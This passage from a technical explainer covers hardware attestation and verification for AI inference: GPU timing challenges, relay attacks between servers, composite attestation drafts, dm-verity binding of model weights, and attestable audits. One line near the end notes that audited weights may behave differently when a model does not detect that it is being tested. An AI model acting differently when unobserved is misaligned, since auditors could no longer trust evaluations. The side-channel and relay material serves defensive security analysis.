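Running real models delayed these tests. On a T4, an older and smaller data-centre GPU, a 7-billion-parameter model occupying about 9 GB delayed the hash puzzles more than a 1.1-billion-parameter model occupying about 2 GB. Larger models also caused longer delays in the matrix puzzles on the H100. But running any of these tests continuously uses power and slows legitimate work on the same GPU.

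The remaining challenge tests what is in the GPU's memory. The challenger first fills 60 GB of it with random data, which the operator cannot compress. It then sends nonces at an unpredictable moment, and the GPU must compute hashes that depend on both the nonces and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In tests on an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds to the response, enough to detect over a network. A 72-billion-parameter model was too large to fit beside the stored data and forced some of that data out, which also caused a visible delay.

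A quick answer to the memory challenge is therefore evidence that the GPU was not holding a very large model at that moment. This could help an auditor check a promise to leave chips unused. It is less practical on a working AI server, which would have to free most of each GPU's memory to answer the challenge.

Monfared and colleagues have not measured how often the tests would flag an honest operator or pass a dishonest one, and they leave the choice of thresholds for particular hardware to later work. They also say that their measurements do not prove correct execution. They propose mixing in the small rounding errors characteristic of a GPU model to discourage operators from answering challenges on different hardware. Their threat model accepts that an operator could still answer challenges on one H100 and run an undeclared model on another, since both H100s would make the same errors.

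### Recognising a chip by its memory timings

Alpay and Alpay address a different part of the problem, which is whether a customer is still using the same GPU. Their method works for someone who can run ordinary programs on a rented GPU but has no administrator rights or access to vendor attestation.

A GPU contains many small processing units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and the time each takes to read from memory depends partly on its position on the chip. The customer's program measures these delays for every SM and several memory regions, then produces a *topology certificate*, which contains hashes of the program, its configuration and a summary of the measurements. The certificate can also include network evidence of the machine's rough location. A verifier can check the certificate without a GPU.

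The measurements were stable during the six-hour RTX 5090 run. Across 358 snapshots of all 170 SMs, the delay for an SM typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025 per cent of the average. A classifier distinguished this GPU's SMs from those of an RTX PRO 6000 with 100 per cent accuracy, even after Alpay and Alpay removed differences in average speed.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the two GPUs are different products with different numbers of SMs. A dishonest provider might well replace one RTX 5090 with another. Alpay and Alpay did not test that case, though they cite earlier work on telling apart GPUs of the same model.

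The method also showed differences between generations. An older V100 had a single memory domain. On an H200, the 132 SMs fell into two groups of 66, and reads from the far side took 31 cycles longer. A B200, which joins two pieces of silicon in one package, had two groups of 74 SMs. Reads within one piece took 278 cycles and reads across the join took 308. A customer who found no such division in a chip sold as a B200 would have good reason to doubt that it was one.

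The certificate's hashes show only that nobody changed the summary after hashing it, not that the GPU produced the timings. Alpay and Alpay's formula for the certificate includes no nonce, so a host that had recorded a GPU's timings might be able to feed them to the customer's program later. The host can also refuse to run the program. Alpay and Alpay therefore limit their conclusion to cooperative hosts, say that the certificate does not establish firmware integrity, and recommend vendor attestation where available.

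### SAGE and the problem of clock speed

An earlier system, *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), used timing to establish that a GPU had started a particular program. It was designed for the A100, which is one generation older than the H100. SAGE doesn't need a secret key inside the GPU, but it relies on Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment, to protect a small verifier program on the server's CPU.

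The verifier sends the GPU a checksum program and random challenges. The program reads its own code in an unpredictable order and combines it with the challenges, while keeping all 108 of the A100's streaming multiprocessors fully occupied. If an attacker changes the code, the checksum will almost certainly be wrong. The attacker could add instructions that supply the original values, but those would delay the answer.

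If the answer is correct and on time, the verifier and the GPU establish a shared secret key. The checksum program then hashes the customer's program so that the verifier can compare the hash with the expected value. It calls the customer's program directly, so an attacker cannot start a different one first.

In the main experiment, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. They then simulated an attack by adding one instruction that did nothing. The shortest time rose to 0.4966 seconds, just enough for the verifier to detect the change.

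That experiment left out one of SAGE's defences, which is meant to stop an attacker from running an altered checksum program while reading from an intact copy elsewhere in memory. In this defence, SAGE can rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs. But the GPU then has to wait for the new instructions, so it uses only 75 per cent of its available computing capacity, which leaves spare time for an attacker. Another version restored full use, but the verifier needed 8 to 39 minutes to check the result, depending on the CPU.

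SAGE also assumes that the GPU driver is trustworthy and that the verifier knows the GPU's exact model and clock speed. The added instruction lengthened the average run by about 0.7 per cent, so an operator who secretly raised the clock speed by 1 per cent could probably hide the delay. To rule this out, the verifier would need a trustworthy reading of the clock speed, which NVIDIA's attestation results do not contain.

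### Power readings can reveal private information

Detailed telemetry can also reveal information about a model's users. In November 2026, Fu and colleagues reported that someone with an ordinary account on a server could estimate a user's age from the GPU's power readings, without seeing the user's text or the model's replies.

The test used an A100 divided into partitions, a common way for several customers to share one GPU. The model stored information from each user's earlier private conversation. When the attacker sent a harmless follow-up to a user's session, the stored information affected which of the model's sub-networks became active. Activating more of them made the computation take longer, and the attacker could see from the power readings when it ended.

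In a test with 60 synthetic users, the attacker's age estimates were off by an average of 9.64 years. Always guessing the median age from the training data gave an error of 11.33 years. The attacker's error fell to 7.78 years in a more controlled run that isolated one part of the model's stored state.

This attack would be difficult to use in practice because it needs repeated requests to the user's session, reference sessions with known contents and a calibration period. It also did only modestly better than guessing in the more realistic test. But reading the power required no special privileges, and Fu and colleagues confirmed that a customer's process in a small partition could read the power of the whole GPU. They advise cloud operators to treat such readings as customer data. After Energon, NVIDIA had already recommended disabling telemetry on partitioned GPUs and in confidential computing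 deployments.

Following that advice would deprive auditors of readings they might want from machines that handle confidential prompts. Less detailed readings could be a compromise. In a validation test for the controlled run, the stored information shifted the time at which the computation ended by about 1.1 seconds on average. A one-minute average would make such a shift much harder to see while still showing whether the GPU was busy. However, an attacker who could repeat the request many times might recover some of the signal.

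## How is a GPU's report tied to the machine that used it?

A GPU's attestation report identifies a chip, lists its measurements and contains the verifier's nonce, but it doesn't identify the confidential virtual machine that the chip is serving. If an operator owns a thousand H100s and a customer sends a nonce, any of them can sign a report that passes every check in NVIDIA's verifier. Software inside the virtual machine ties the GPU to that machine, and the customer learns about that software from the CPU's quote.

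### How the driver makes the link

The keys of the encrypted SPDM session between the driver and the GPU tie the GPU's report to the machine that used it. Only the GPU that took part in the key exchange can decrypt what the driver sends. If that GPU produced the report, the customer's data goes to the chip that the report describes. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), a draft standard for how confidential virtual machines accept devices, notes that SPDM needs the host only to deliver messages. A host could forward the whole session to a GPU in another building, but then the prompts would go to that GPU too, still encrypted.

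Accounts differ on what happens when an attestation check fails. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a GPU that withholds its session keys until the attestation evidence passes validation. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the keys come before attestation, but programs can run only after it succeeds. Gu and colleagues instead describe the user choosing to make the GPU ready. If Gu and colleagues are right, software in the virtual machine decides whether to stop, and altered software could skip the check.

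The customer therefore needs to know which driver and attestation software the virtual machine is running. In an Intel quote, the MRTD register covers the virtual machine's initial contents, which according to CENSUS are typically just its boot firmware. Four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, record what loads later. A customer who compares only MRTD with a reference value has not checked the GPU driver.

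CENSUS suggests covering the driver with Linux features such as dm-verity, which checks a disk's contents against a known hash, or IMA, which measures files as the system loads them. In its tests, CENSUS could predict RTMR1 exactly from the operating-system image but did not work out RTMR0 in advance. Even a careful customer may therefore lack an independent reference value for some registers.

*C8s* (2026), a design for running clusters of confidential virtual machines, calls the CPU "the attestation trust anchor" because anyone who can forge a CPU quote can claim that any driver is running. A genuine GPU report then proves very little about where the work happens.

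### Getting the combined result to the customer

CENSUS joined the two kinds of evidence by hand in Google's cloud, because Intel's combined service did not yet work there in April 2025. The procedure had five steps:

1. The client sends a nonce. A server program inside the virtual machine creates a key pair and a certificate containing the nonce.
2. The program requests a CPU quote and puts the nonce and a hash of the certificate in the report data, the field that attested software fills itself.
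3. The client checks the quote, its measurements and the certificate's hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection to the holder of that certificate and asks for GPU attestation.
5. The program confirms that the GPU is in confidential computing mode and ready for work, attests it, and returns the resulting token over the same connection.

The client then uploads its workload through the same server. Since the token comes from a program the client has already identified, a GPU report from elsewhere would have to get past that program. In this design, the server generates a new nonce for the GPU instead of passing on the client's. The client therefore trusts the virtual machine's software both to use the right GPU and to ensure that the GPU's report is fresh.

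*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) instead describes placing the GPU's report in the report data field of the CPU's quote. That field holds only 64 bytes, so in practice it would have to contain a hash of the report. One Intel signature then covers both pieces of evidence, so nobody can swap the GPU report afterward.

Embedding a GPU's report in the virtual machine's report does not by itself prove that the GPU is attached to that machine. Intel's hardware signs whatever bytes the software supplies, so a careless or malicious program could embed a report from any GPU it could reach. The customer also needs to confirm from the measurements that the program doing the embedding includes only reports that its own driver obtained over its own session with the GPU.

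### A relay that separate checks miss

Suppose an operator has two servers. Server A runs a genuine confidential virtual machine, but its H100 has confidential computing mode off, so the host can read the GPU's memory. Server B has an idle H100 in confidential computing mode. The software on server A uses whatever GPU it finds.

A customer who checks the CPU and GPU separately sends a nonce to the operator's service and asks for both kinds of evidence. The virtual machine on server A returns a valid quote containing the nonce. The operator forwards the same nonce to server B, whose GPU signs a report that also contains it. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and fresh, so they pass Intel's and NVIDIA's checks. The customer then sends a confidential prompt, server A passes it to the exposed GPU, and the operator reads it.

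For a joint check, the customer requires different software in the virtual machine. It must attest its own GPU over the encrypted session, stop if that fails, and otherwise request a quote with the report data

D = H(n, K, R)

where H is a hash function and K is the virtual machine's public key. The customer receives n, K and R, recomputes D and compares it with the value in the quote.

On server A, this software cannot open a confidential session with the GPU, so it stops before requesting the quote. The operator can still get R from server B, but they have no quote from server A with a matching D. Changing the software to accept R would change its measurements.

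Including K prevents another version of the trick, in which the operator presents server B's complete evidence but sends the prompts to server A. The customer encrypts the prompts with K, and only the virtual machine on server B can decrypt them.

An attacker who can sign false CPU quotes can still defeat the joint check. TEE.fail demonstrated this with physical access to a server and a borrowed GPU report.

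The same kind of substitution can affect other pairs of evidence. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a "mix-and-match" attack that combines evidence from different machines. The paper's defence links a confidential virtual machine's measurements to evidence from the cloud provider's TPM, so that both must come from the same physical server. This helps a customer who trusts the cloud provider but not whoever rents the server, though it is much less useful to a regulator who suspects the provider.

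### Two verifiers in Intel Trust Authority

Intel Trust Authority is the Intel service that passes GPU evidence on to NVIDIA. Intel (2026) calls the procedure *composite attestation*, meaning that it combines evidence from several components. A client program collects the CPU quote and the GPU evidence separately and sends both to Intel. When NVIDIA returns a signed token, Intel checks that token's certificate and includes the GPU results in its own token. One request can cover up to eight GPUs.

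The relying party gets one token signed by Intel, but depends on both companies' services being available. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, even for the CPU. The nonce can also expire before a slow reply arrives.

Intel uses "composite" to mean that the result has several verifiers and covers more than one device. The devices can be in different machines, since Intel's documentation allows the GPU to be in a remote server if its driver runs there too. In Intel's sample token, the CPU and GPU sections have different nonces, and no claim records that the two belong together. The relay between servers A and B could produce such a token if the operator controlled the program that collected the evidence. A relying party has to get the binding from the quote's measurements and report data, as in the joint check.

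Summary fields can also mislead. In the sample, the GPU section's overall result is "true", but that result covers only the GPUs. The CPU's status is "OutOfDate", with six Intel security advisories listed. A key server that checked only the overall result would release a model's decryption key to a machine whose CPU needed security updates.

### The draft standard for composite results

The attestation-result format from Kostal and colleagues would give relying parties a common way to read such results. The latest version found, dated July 2026, covers Intel virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud and expires in January 2027. The IETF's tracker listed the previous version as an individual draft with no assigned stream, so the format should not yet count as a standard.

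Under the draft, a relying party should release secrets only when the verifier has established that every component is trusted and that all of them are bound together. If only seven of eight GPUs pass, the virtual machine gets no key. This wastes seven good GPUs for a while, but the relying party doesn't have to work out which of them might pass data to the eighth.

An optional claim records whether all components are "provably bound to each other" as "true", "false" or "unknown". The draft does not specify what a verifier must check before writing "true". One verifier might recompute a hash in the report data, while another might only compare nonces, a check that would miss the relay described above. Relying parties should treat a missing or "unknown" value as a failure and ask how their verifier sets the value.

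In the draft's sample token, this claim is "true" and the overall status is "affirming". Further down, the CPU's status is again "OutOfDate", and the verifier found no reference values for the GPU's fuses or part of its firmware. The values are illustrative, but a relying party with strict requirements would have to read the details.

Kostal and colleagues assume that the set of devices stays fixed after setup, which limits where the format applies. The attestation result describes only the moment when the verifier's evidence was collected. If the host could plug in another GPU later, that GPU could receive secrets without having passed a check, so the platform must block such changes or repeat the attestation.

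The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data directly with each other, for example over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. A service can still use the format for eight GPUs that each run a separate copy of a model. But the draft doesn't cover models split across several GPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results. Services split the largest models this way because they don't fit in one GPU.

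A newer draft that takes the operator's perspective, *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), proposes that a server's root of trust sign one token containing the verifier's nonce and a hash of each device's evidence. Each device's own signature stays intact and must cover the same nonce. Otherwise someone could combine a current server report with an old GPU report.

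This would let a data-centre operator check a whole server at once. The check catches a substituted GPU only if the verifier already has a list of which devices belong in that server. An auditor with a reliable list could detect the relay described above, because server B's GPU would not be on the list for server A. But Sun and colleagues do not cover attestation by the customer's virtual machine, and they do not claim to prove a device's physical location or prevent relays at the connection level.

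### How TDISP and IDE could tighten the link

GPUs in confidential computing mode usually exchange data with the virtual machine through *bounce buffers*, areas of ordinary memory that both sides can access. The driver encrypts data and places it in the buffer, and the GPU copies it out and decrypts it.

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured the slowdown on NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell GPU. Matrix multiplication ran at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed, but the transfer rate into the GPU fell from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second. Each transfer also had a fixed setup time of roughly 330 microseconds. Language models that made many small transfers lost 13 to 27 per cent of their throughput, although disabling one scheduling option recovered more than half of the loss in one test.

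Two standards for PCIe, the usual connection between a CPU and its devices, could replace the buffers. *Integrity and Data Encryption* (IDE) encrypts the connection in hardware. The *TEE Device Interface Security Protocol* (TDISP) governs how a confidential virtual machine accepts a device and lets it access private memory. In outline:

1. Trusted firmware on the CPU's side authenticates the GPU using SPDM and sets up the encryption keys for the connection.
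2. The GPU locks the configuration of the interface that the virtual machine will use.
3. The virtual machine obtains a report on the locked interface, including the memory ranges it uses, and checks it with the GPU's measurements.
4. If the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the GPU can read and write its private memory directly.

The GPU issues the interface report only once the interface is locked or running. According to Poirier and colleagues, the GPU's firmware then prevents untrusted software from changing the interface. If the firmware works correctly, a host therefore cannot show the virtual machine a safe configuration and change it afterward.

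TDISP would also let the CPU's trusted firmware vouch for the connection, whereas with bounce buffers the customer depends on the driver in the virtual machine to identify the GPU. Under TDISP, the firmware sets up the keys itself, so a confidential virtual machine can later ask it to certify the device. A Linux kernel commit message gives this as the reason for not letting an ordinary host driver install the keys. On Intel systems, this firmware is the TDX module, whose measurement already appears in every quote.

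A remote customer would still need that information in signed evidence. Poirier and colleagues propose a format for device evidence that can be included in a larger token for the whole platform. The customer could then check that the CPU's firmware had connected this virtual machine to this GPU, while relying less on the virtual machine's own software.

Support for these standards is incomplete. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support them, and NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper described their use with Blackwell as a future option. Linux developers are adding TDISP in four stages, which Kardashevskiy (2026) lists in *PCI/TSM*: encrypting the connection, locking and accepting devices, enabling secure memory access, and device attestation. The February patches for AMD processors belonged to the second stage. A month later, Xu (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, proposed Intel patches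 that covered only encryption of the connection. At that point Linux still lacked device attestation, the stage that matters most for remote attestation.

Kostal and colleagues' format already allows for the change. Its claim about the purpose of a GPU check can distinguish bounce buffers from TDISP, so a relying party could require TDISP once its provider offers it.

### Several GPUs in one virtual machine

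In *Protected PCIe*, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for Hopper GPUs, one confidential virtual machine receives all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitch chips that route traffic between them. The driver encrypts data between the CPU and the GPUs, but data between the GPUs travels over NVLink unencrypted. NVIDIA relies on the fact that no other customer shares those connections.

A switch with malicious firmware could read or redirect that unencrypted traffic, so the customer has to check the switches too. NVIDIA's *Attestation* guide describes switch attestation for this mode, which requires compatible switches and a switch driver in the virtual machine. A complete check covers eight GPUs and four switches, and the eight GPU reports would still pass if the verifier skipped one switch.

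Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic, and several customers can share one server. The host divides the GPUs into partitions of one, two, four or eight. *Fabric Manager*, a program on the host, configures the switches before each virtual machine starts. Providers no longer have to give a customer all eight GPUs, but each customer now depends on routing that the host controls.

Yin and Wang tested this arrangement on a server with eight B300s. They started two confidential virtual machines with two GPUs each, and each virtual machine saw only its own pair. Within one virtual machine, the GPUs exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second. Yin and Wang took each measurement only once, during a limited period of access. The server behaved correctly in normal use, but they did not test what a malicious Fabric Manager could do.

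They also listed what a tenant, meaning the customer whose virtual machine uses the GPUs, can verify:

| Component | Can the tenant verify it? |
|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machine | Yes, through the Intel quote |
| Each GPU's firmware and configuration | Yes, through its attestation report |
| Confidential computing mode and ready state | Yes, from inside the virtual machine |
| Health and layout of the NVLink connections | Only as they appear inside the virtual machine |
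| Fabric Manager's program and configuration | No |
| Routing tables in the switches | No |

The last two rows matter because the routing tables determine where NVLink traffic can go. A tenant might see two healthy, connected GPUs and still be unable to prove that the switches send their traffic nowhere else. Encryption should limit the harm, since misdirected data would be unreadable without the keys. But the host could at least disrupt the traffic, and the tenant has no signed record of how the host set up the routes.

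A remote customer who only uses a chatbot is in a weaker position than the tenant because the customer cannot look inside the virtual machine. For the customer, even the ready state and the layout of the connections are only as trustworthy as the attested software that reports them.

Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into its own attested virtual machine, having the system sign the routing state, and adding TDISP-style attestation later. Until providers do this, a tenant can avoid depending on Fabric Manager by using a single GPU connected over PCIe, but the model must then fit in that GPU's memory. The RTX Pro 6000, which Yin and Wang also tested, has 96 gigabytes.

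## How is a particular model tied to the attested machine?

A GPU's attestation report contains no hash of the model's weights. The GPU receives the weights as ordinary data after it has booted, just as it receives prompts. Software in the confidential virtual machine therefore has to measure the model, and the customer uses the CPU's quote to identify that software.

The quote does not automatically cover the model either, because the weights arrive after the launch measurement. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models on attested machines, solves this by making the launch measurement cover both the expected hash of the weights and the code that will check the weights against it. The customer can then learn which weights the machine will accept before the machine has read any of them.

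### Ways to include the weights

The simplest approach is to put the weights in the virtual machine's boot image, so that one measurement covers both the code and the model. Tinfoil decided against this because most of the image is the same for every model, and it wanted to maintain one image and attach different models to it. This approach can also require too much memory. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which keep their files in memory and can need several times the image's size to run, so it had to receive the weights after launch.

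Providers can get a similar result with containers, which are software packages that run inside a virtual machine. Imamura describes a scheme in which the host supplies a list of permitted container images and records the list's hash in a field of the CPU's evidence. A measured program in the virtual machine checks the list against that field, then starts only images on the list. If a container image includes the model's weights, the image's hash covers them too.

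Another approach uses a runtime register, such as Intel's RTMRs. Measured software hashes the weights and extends the register with the result:

new = SHA-384(old || digest)

If the software first adds a digest c for its configuration and then a digest w for the weights, a register that started at zero ends up holding SHA-384(SHA-384(0 || c) || w), where || means joining two strings of bytes. The verifier receives a log of the digests, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the register value in the quote. If the operator deletes or reorders a log entry, the two values no longer match.

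IMA, the Linux feature that measures files, can make these entries automatically. It logs the path and hash of each file that its policy covers, and the verifier can accept or reject particular combinations. But a register records what the software measured, which may differ from what it used. If a server loads an approved model and later loads another, the log may list both without showing which one answered a particular question. If a program loads the second model without measuring it, the log has no entry for that model. The verifier therefore also needs to know that the measured software records every model it loads.

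The software must also hash the same copy it uses. If it hashes a file on disk and then reads the file again to load it, a malicious host can swap the file between the two reads. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by hashing inputs only after loading them into the virtual machine's protected memory.

Developers use key release to protect encrypted weights, and it also restricts a model to machines that pass attestation. In *C8s*, the decryption keys stay in hardware-encrypted memory after their release. The owner learns where the weights can go, but a customer learns less, because the same key might decrypt several models and ordinary disk encryption does not reliably detect altered data. To identify the model, customers still need a hash. They also depend on whoever runs the key service, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes a compromised key-release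 administrator from the threats its design covers.

### A 140-gigabyte model on a verified disk

Tinfoil's system, Modelwrap, puts the weights on a read-only disk and checks each block as the machine reads it. It uses dm-verity, which Android phones have used to check their system software since 2013.

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 GB, because each parameter needs two bytes. Dividing this into blocks of 4 KiB, or 4,096 bytes, gives about 34 million blocks. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so one 4 KiB block can hold 128 hashes. Modelwrap hashes the weight blocks, packs those hashes into new blocks, hashes the new blocks, and continues until one block remains:

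| Level | Number of blocks | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 | The model |
| 1 | 267,029 | Hashes of the weight blocks |
| 2 | 2,087 | Hashes of the level 1 blocks |
| 3 | 17 | Hashes of the level 2 blocks |
| 4 | 1 | Hashes of the level 3 blocks |

The hash of the single block at level 4 is the *root hash*. These 32 bytes depend on every bit of the model. The four levels of hashes take up about 1.1 GB, or 0.8 per cent of the model's size, which agrees with the storage overhead Tinfoil measured.

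The root hash goes on the kernel's command line, a list of settings that the kernel receives at startup and the machine's attestation covers. When the inference server reads a block of weights, dm-verity hashes the block and compares the result with the entry at level 1. It then checks the level 1 block against level 2, and so on up to the root. This takes five hashes, without reading the rest of the 140 GB.

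If the host changes one bit of the weights, the block's hash no longer matches and the server gets a read error. The host could also alter the stored hashes, but that would change the root hash. It could then put the new root hash on the command line, but that would change the machine's measurement, which the customer can see in the quote.

Tinfoil considered signing the model's files and checking the signature after download, but rejected this because a malicious hypervisor could change the disk after the check. With dm-verity, the kernel checks data just before passing it to the server, so a successful swap would have to happen inside the virtual machine's protected memory.

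These checks mostly slow startup. Tinfoil found that loading a model from a fast drive took about 80 per cent longer with them. Building the disk image for Kimi K2, a 554 GB model, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, but the provider has to do this only once. After the weights reach the GPU's memory, dm-verity no longer slows the model down, but it also cannot detect changes to the weights there.

### Substitutions that the disk check detects and misses

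The check detects changes to one disk. Many things that affect an answer are not on that disk:

| Change | Does the disk check detect it? | What the customer also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | Yes | Nothing more |
| Files of a smaller or older model | Yes, if the customer knows which root hash to expect | The expected root hash |
| Lower precision, applied after loading | No | Measured server settings |
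| An adapter loaded from elsewhere | No | A hash of the adapter, or code that refuses adapters |
| A different system prompt | No | A hash of the system prompt |
| Different sampling settings or context length | No | Measured settings, or a record of them with each answer |
| Code that loads the approved weights but answers with others | No | A review of the measured code |

An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. An operator could load the approved 140 GB model, add an adapter that makes it recommend certain products, and still show the correct root hash. To prevent this, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) measures the weights of both the base model and its adapter at startup.

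System prompts need similar treatment. In the grant-scoring system that Bicakci proposes, an auditor can check the prompt template as well as the model and rubric, because changing the template could affect a score as much as changing the weights. Sampling settings control how randomly a model chooses its words, and users can often set them for each request. A launch measurement cannot cover settings chosen later, so the software would have to record them with the answer.

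Dishonest server code is the hardest case. It could read all 140 GB through dm-verity, discard it and send the customer's prompts to a cheaper model on another machine. The CPU's quote would still contain the correct root hash, and dm-verity would have worked correctly. Tinfoil tells customers that a matching root hash means the machine is running exactly those weights, but this is true only if the measured server code uses them. Tinfoil uses unmodified versions of public software such as vLLM, a widely used inference server, so outsiders can inspect most of the relevant code.

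Systems that combine several models need a check for each one. *KNOX* (2026) describes an AI agent in which one model plans actions, another carries them out and a third judges them. It hashes each model's weights once per run so that the operator cannot quietly replace one of them. An operator who could swap only the judge might get a forbidden action approved.

### COCOON's model validation

COCOON is a network in which server owners run AI models for others and receive payment through the TON blockchain. An owner could cheat customers by advertising an expensive model and running a cheap one. The servers use NVIDIA GPUs and Intel confidential virtual machines. COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing* states that models are too large to include in Intel's measurements, so the network also uses dm-verity.

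A build script downloads a particular version of a model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. It packs the files into an archive in a fixed order with standardised timestamps, then computes the root hash. Anyone who repeats the process should get the same hash. The server advertises the model's name with this hash. Several virtual machines on one server can safely share the same disk because none of them can write to it.

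The expected hash reaches the virtual machine as part of its configuration. Customers should confirm that the CPU's evidence covers this configuration, because a host that could change both the disk and the expected hash could make any model pass the disk check.

COCOON also checks the GPU when the virtual machine starts, and startup fails if the GPU does not pass. The customer's certificate does not currently include the result, so the customer has to infer from the measurement of the boot software that the check happened. This is reasonable if the customer has a trustworthy reference value for that software, but it gives them no separate GPU evidence to examine. Each virtual machine can use only one GPU, which rules out the largest models for now.

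### How a verifier learns what a hash stands for

A customer cannot work backwards from an unfamiliar 32-byte root hash to the model. If the weights are public, they can download the same version, run the same packaging program and compare the hashes. The program has to be *reproducible*, meaning that the same input always gives identical output. File order and timestamps matter because either could change the hash without changing the model.

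The same applies to the server's code if its source is public. Few customers will rebuild it themselves, but they can benefit if someone they trust has done so.

Public logs make it harder for a provider to show different customers different reference values. According to Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, the company lists the hashes of its firmware, virtual machine image and weights in a public code repository. An automated process builds each release and adds its measurements to a public log from which entries cannot be removed. If Tinfoil made a special image to spy on one customer, that customer's software could reject it because its measurement would not be in the log. Tinfoil could add the measurement, but that would leave permanent evidence of the image.

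A log entry does not show that anyone has inspected the software. The log in this example deters Tinfoil only if somebody watches it and asks what each new release is for.

None of this lets a customer examine secret weights. To learn anything beyond whether the model has changed, the customer needs evidence from someone or something that has had access to the weights.

### Audits of secret weights

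*Attestable Audits*, by researchers at Cambridge, uses an attested machine to test a secret model. The developer doesn't have to reveal the weights, and the auditor doesn't have to reveal the test questions, which the developer might otherwise train on. The design has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large, the machine makes a smaller version by reducing the precision of its weights. It then publishes signed evidence that links the hashes of the two versions.
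2. **Audit.** The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions. The machine runs the test and publishes signed evidence that links the hashes of the model, code and questions to the score.
3. **Use.** A machine that serves customers retrieves this evidence from a public log and includes it in its own attestation. It loads the developer's model and stops if the hash does not match the audited one.

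The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B with each weight reduced to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summarisation and toxic content.

Nitro Enclaves cannot use GPUs, so the test was slow. The enclave generated 1.84 tokens (fragments of words) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the GPU, $2.61 on an ordinary CPU and $5.80 in the enclave, or about 48 times the GPU cost. The paper gives 21.7 times, but its own prices show that this figure is for the CPU. The researchers expect a version that uses confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

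The preparation stage also has a weakness, because compressing the model may change its score. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, while the original 16-bit model scored 58.9 per cent on the GPU. Part of the gap may come from a different context size, but a regulator should not assume that a score for the compressed model also applies to the original, since the signed evidence proves only that one was made from the other.

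The prototype requires trust in Amazon, which makes the enclave technology and operates the servers. Imamura adds that Nitro Enclaves rely on the hypervisor for isolation, unlike Intel's and AMD's designs. The prototype might satisfy a developer who rents servers from Amazon, but it would not help a regulator who suspected Amazon.

Imamura's own proposal, attestable audit, uses a similar method to check closed-source software. An attested machine builds the secret source code and signs a statement that links the source's hash to the finished program's hash. Another attested machine analyses the same source and signs its findings. The verifier checks that both statements contain the same source hash, and that the program's hash matches the one in the running machine's evidence. Weights need no build step, so an audit statement can refer to their hash directly. Imamura's prototype analysed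 Python code and did not test a model.

A developer can run many audits and publish only the good results, so Imamura recommends that the relying party specify in advance which audit it requires. The relying party also has to trust the audit tools, since the machine will produce a valid signature for the output of a poor test.

Even a good audit covers the model's behaviour only under the conditions tested. A matching hash shows that the customer is using the audited weights, but those weights may behave differently with another system prompt or when the model does not detect a test.

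### Evidence about how a model was made

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) extends the same idea to training. It proposes verifiable versions of model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's training and test results. Developers normally write these without any outside check.

Laminator runs the training or the test inside an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area for a single program. A small script hashes the inputs and outputs, and the CPU signs a statement containing the hashes. One statement might link a training dataset to a model, and another might link the same model to its accuracy on a test dataset. Because both contain the model's hash, a verifier can conclude that the model with that accuracy came from that training dataset.

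This added at most 0.32 per cent to training time and 0.35 per cent to accuracy tests. The models were tiny by current standards (the largest was 59 MB), and all ran on a CPU. Attesting a single prediction added between 40 and 3,955 per cent, because the prediction itself was so quick. Duddu and colleagues reduced this by signing results with a key held in the enclave. They list the remaining overhead as between 0.17 and 1.17 per cent, but their timings show that these figures are ratios, so the overhead is actually 17 to 117 per cent.

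Chantasantitam and colleagues applied the method to language models, using Intel TDX and an H100. Their system can attest fine-tuning, compression to lower precision, benchmark tests and conversations. A verifier could trace a secret model's hash to a known base model and a known fine-tuning dataset, and so learn more than they would from the hash alone.

Large training datasets often stay on a disk that the host controls, and training software reads their records in random order. An ordinary running hash would give a different answer for each order. The researchers instead use a *multiset hash*, which multiplies the hashes of the records together:

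MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

Here b is a record joined to its position in the dataset, h(b) is its hash as a number in a finite field, and M_b is how many times the software read it. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so honest random sampling does not change the hash. Including the position prevents the host from supplying record 7 when the software asked for record 12.

Adding each record took about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds. Fine-tuning is slow enough that the whole system lengthened it by no more than 2.3 per cent. Calculating simple statistics about a dataset takes much less time per record, and the system increased the total time for that task from 332 to 577 minutes.

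Hashing the weights adds another fixed delay. Llama-3.1-8B takes up 15 GB at full precision, and hashing it took about 27 seconds. Answering one question therefore took 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5. In a session with 50 questions, the total rose only from 227 to 256 seconds. At the same speed, hashing the 140 GB model would take more than four minutes, so a busy service would have to hash it once at startup and rely on the weights staying unchanged in memory.

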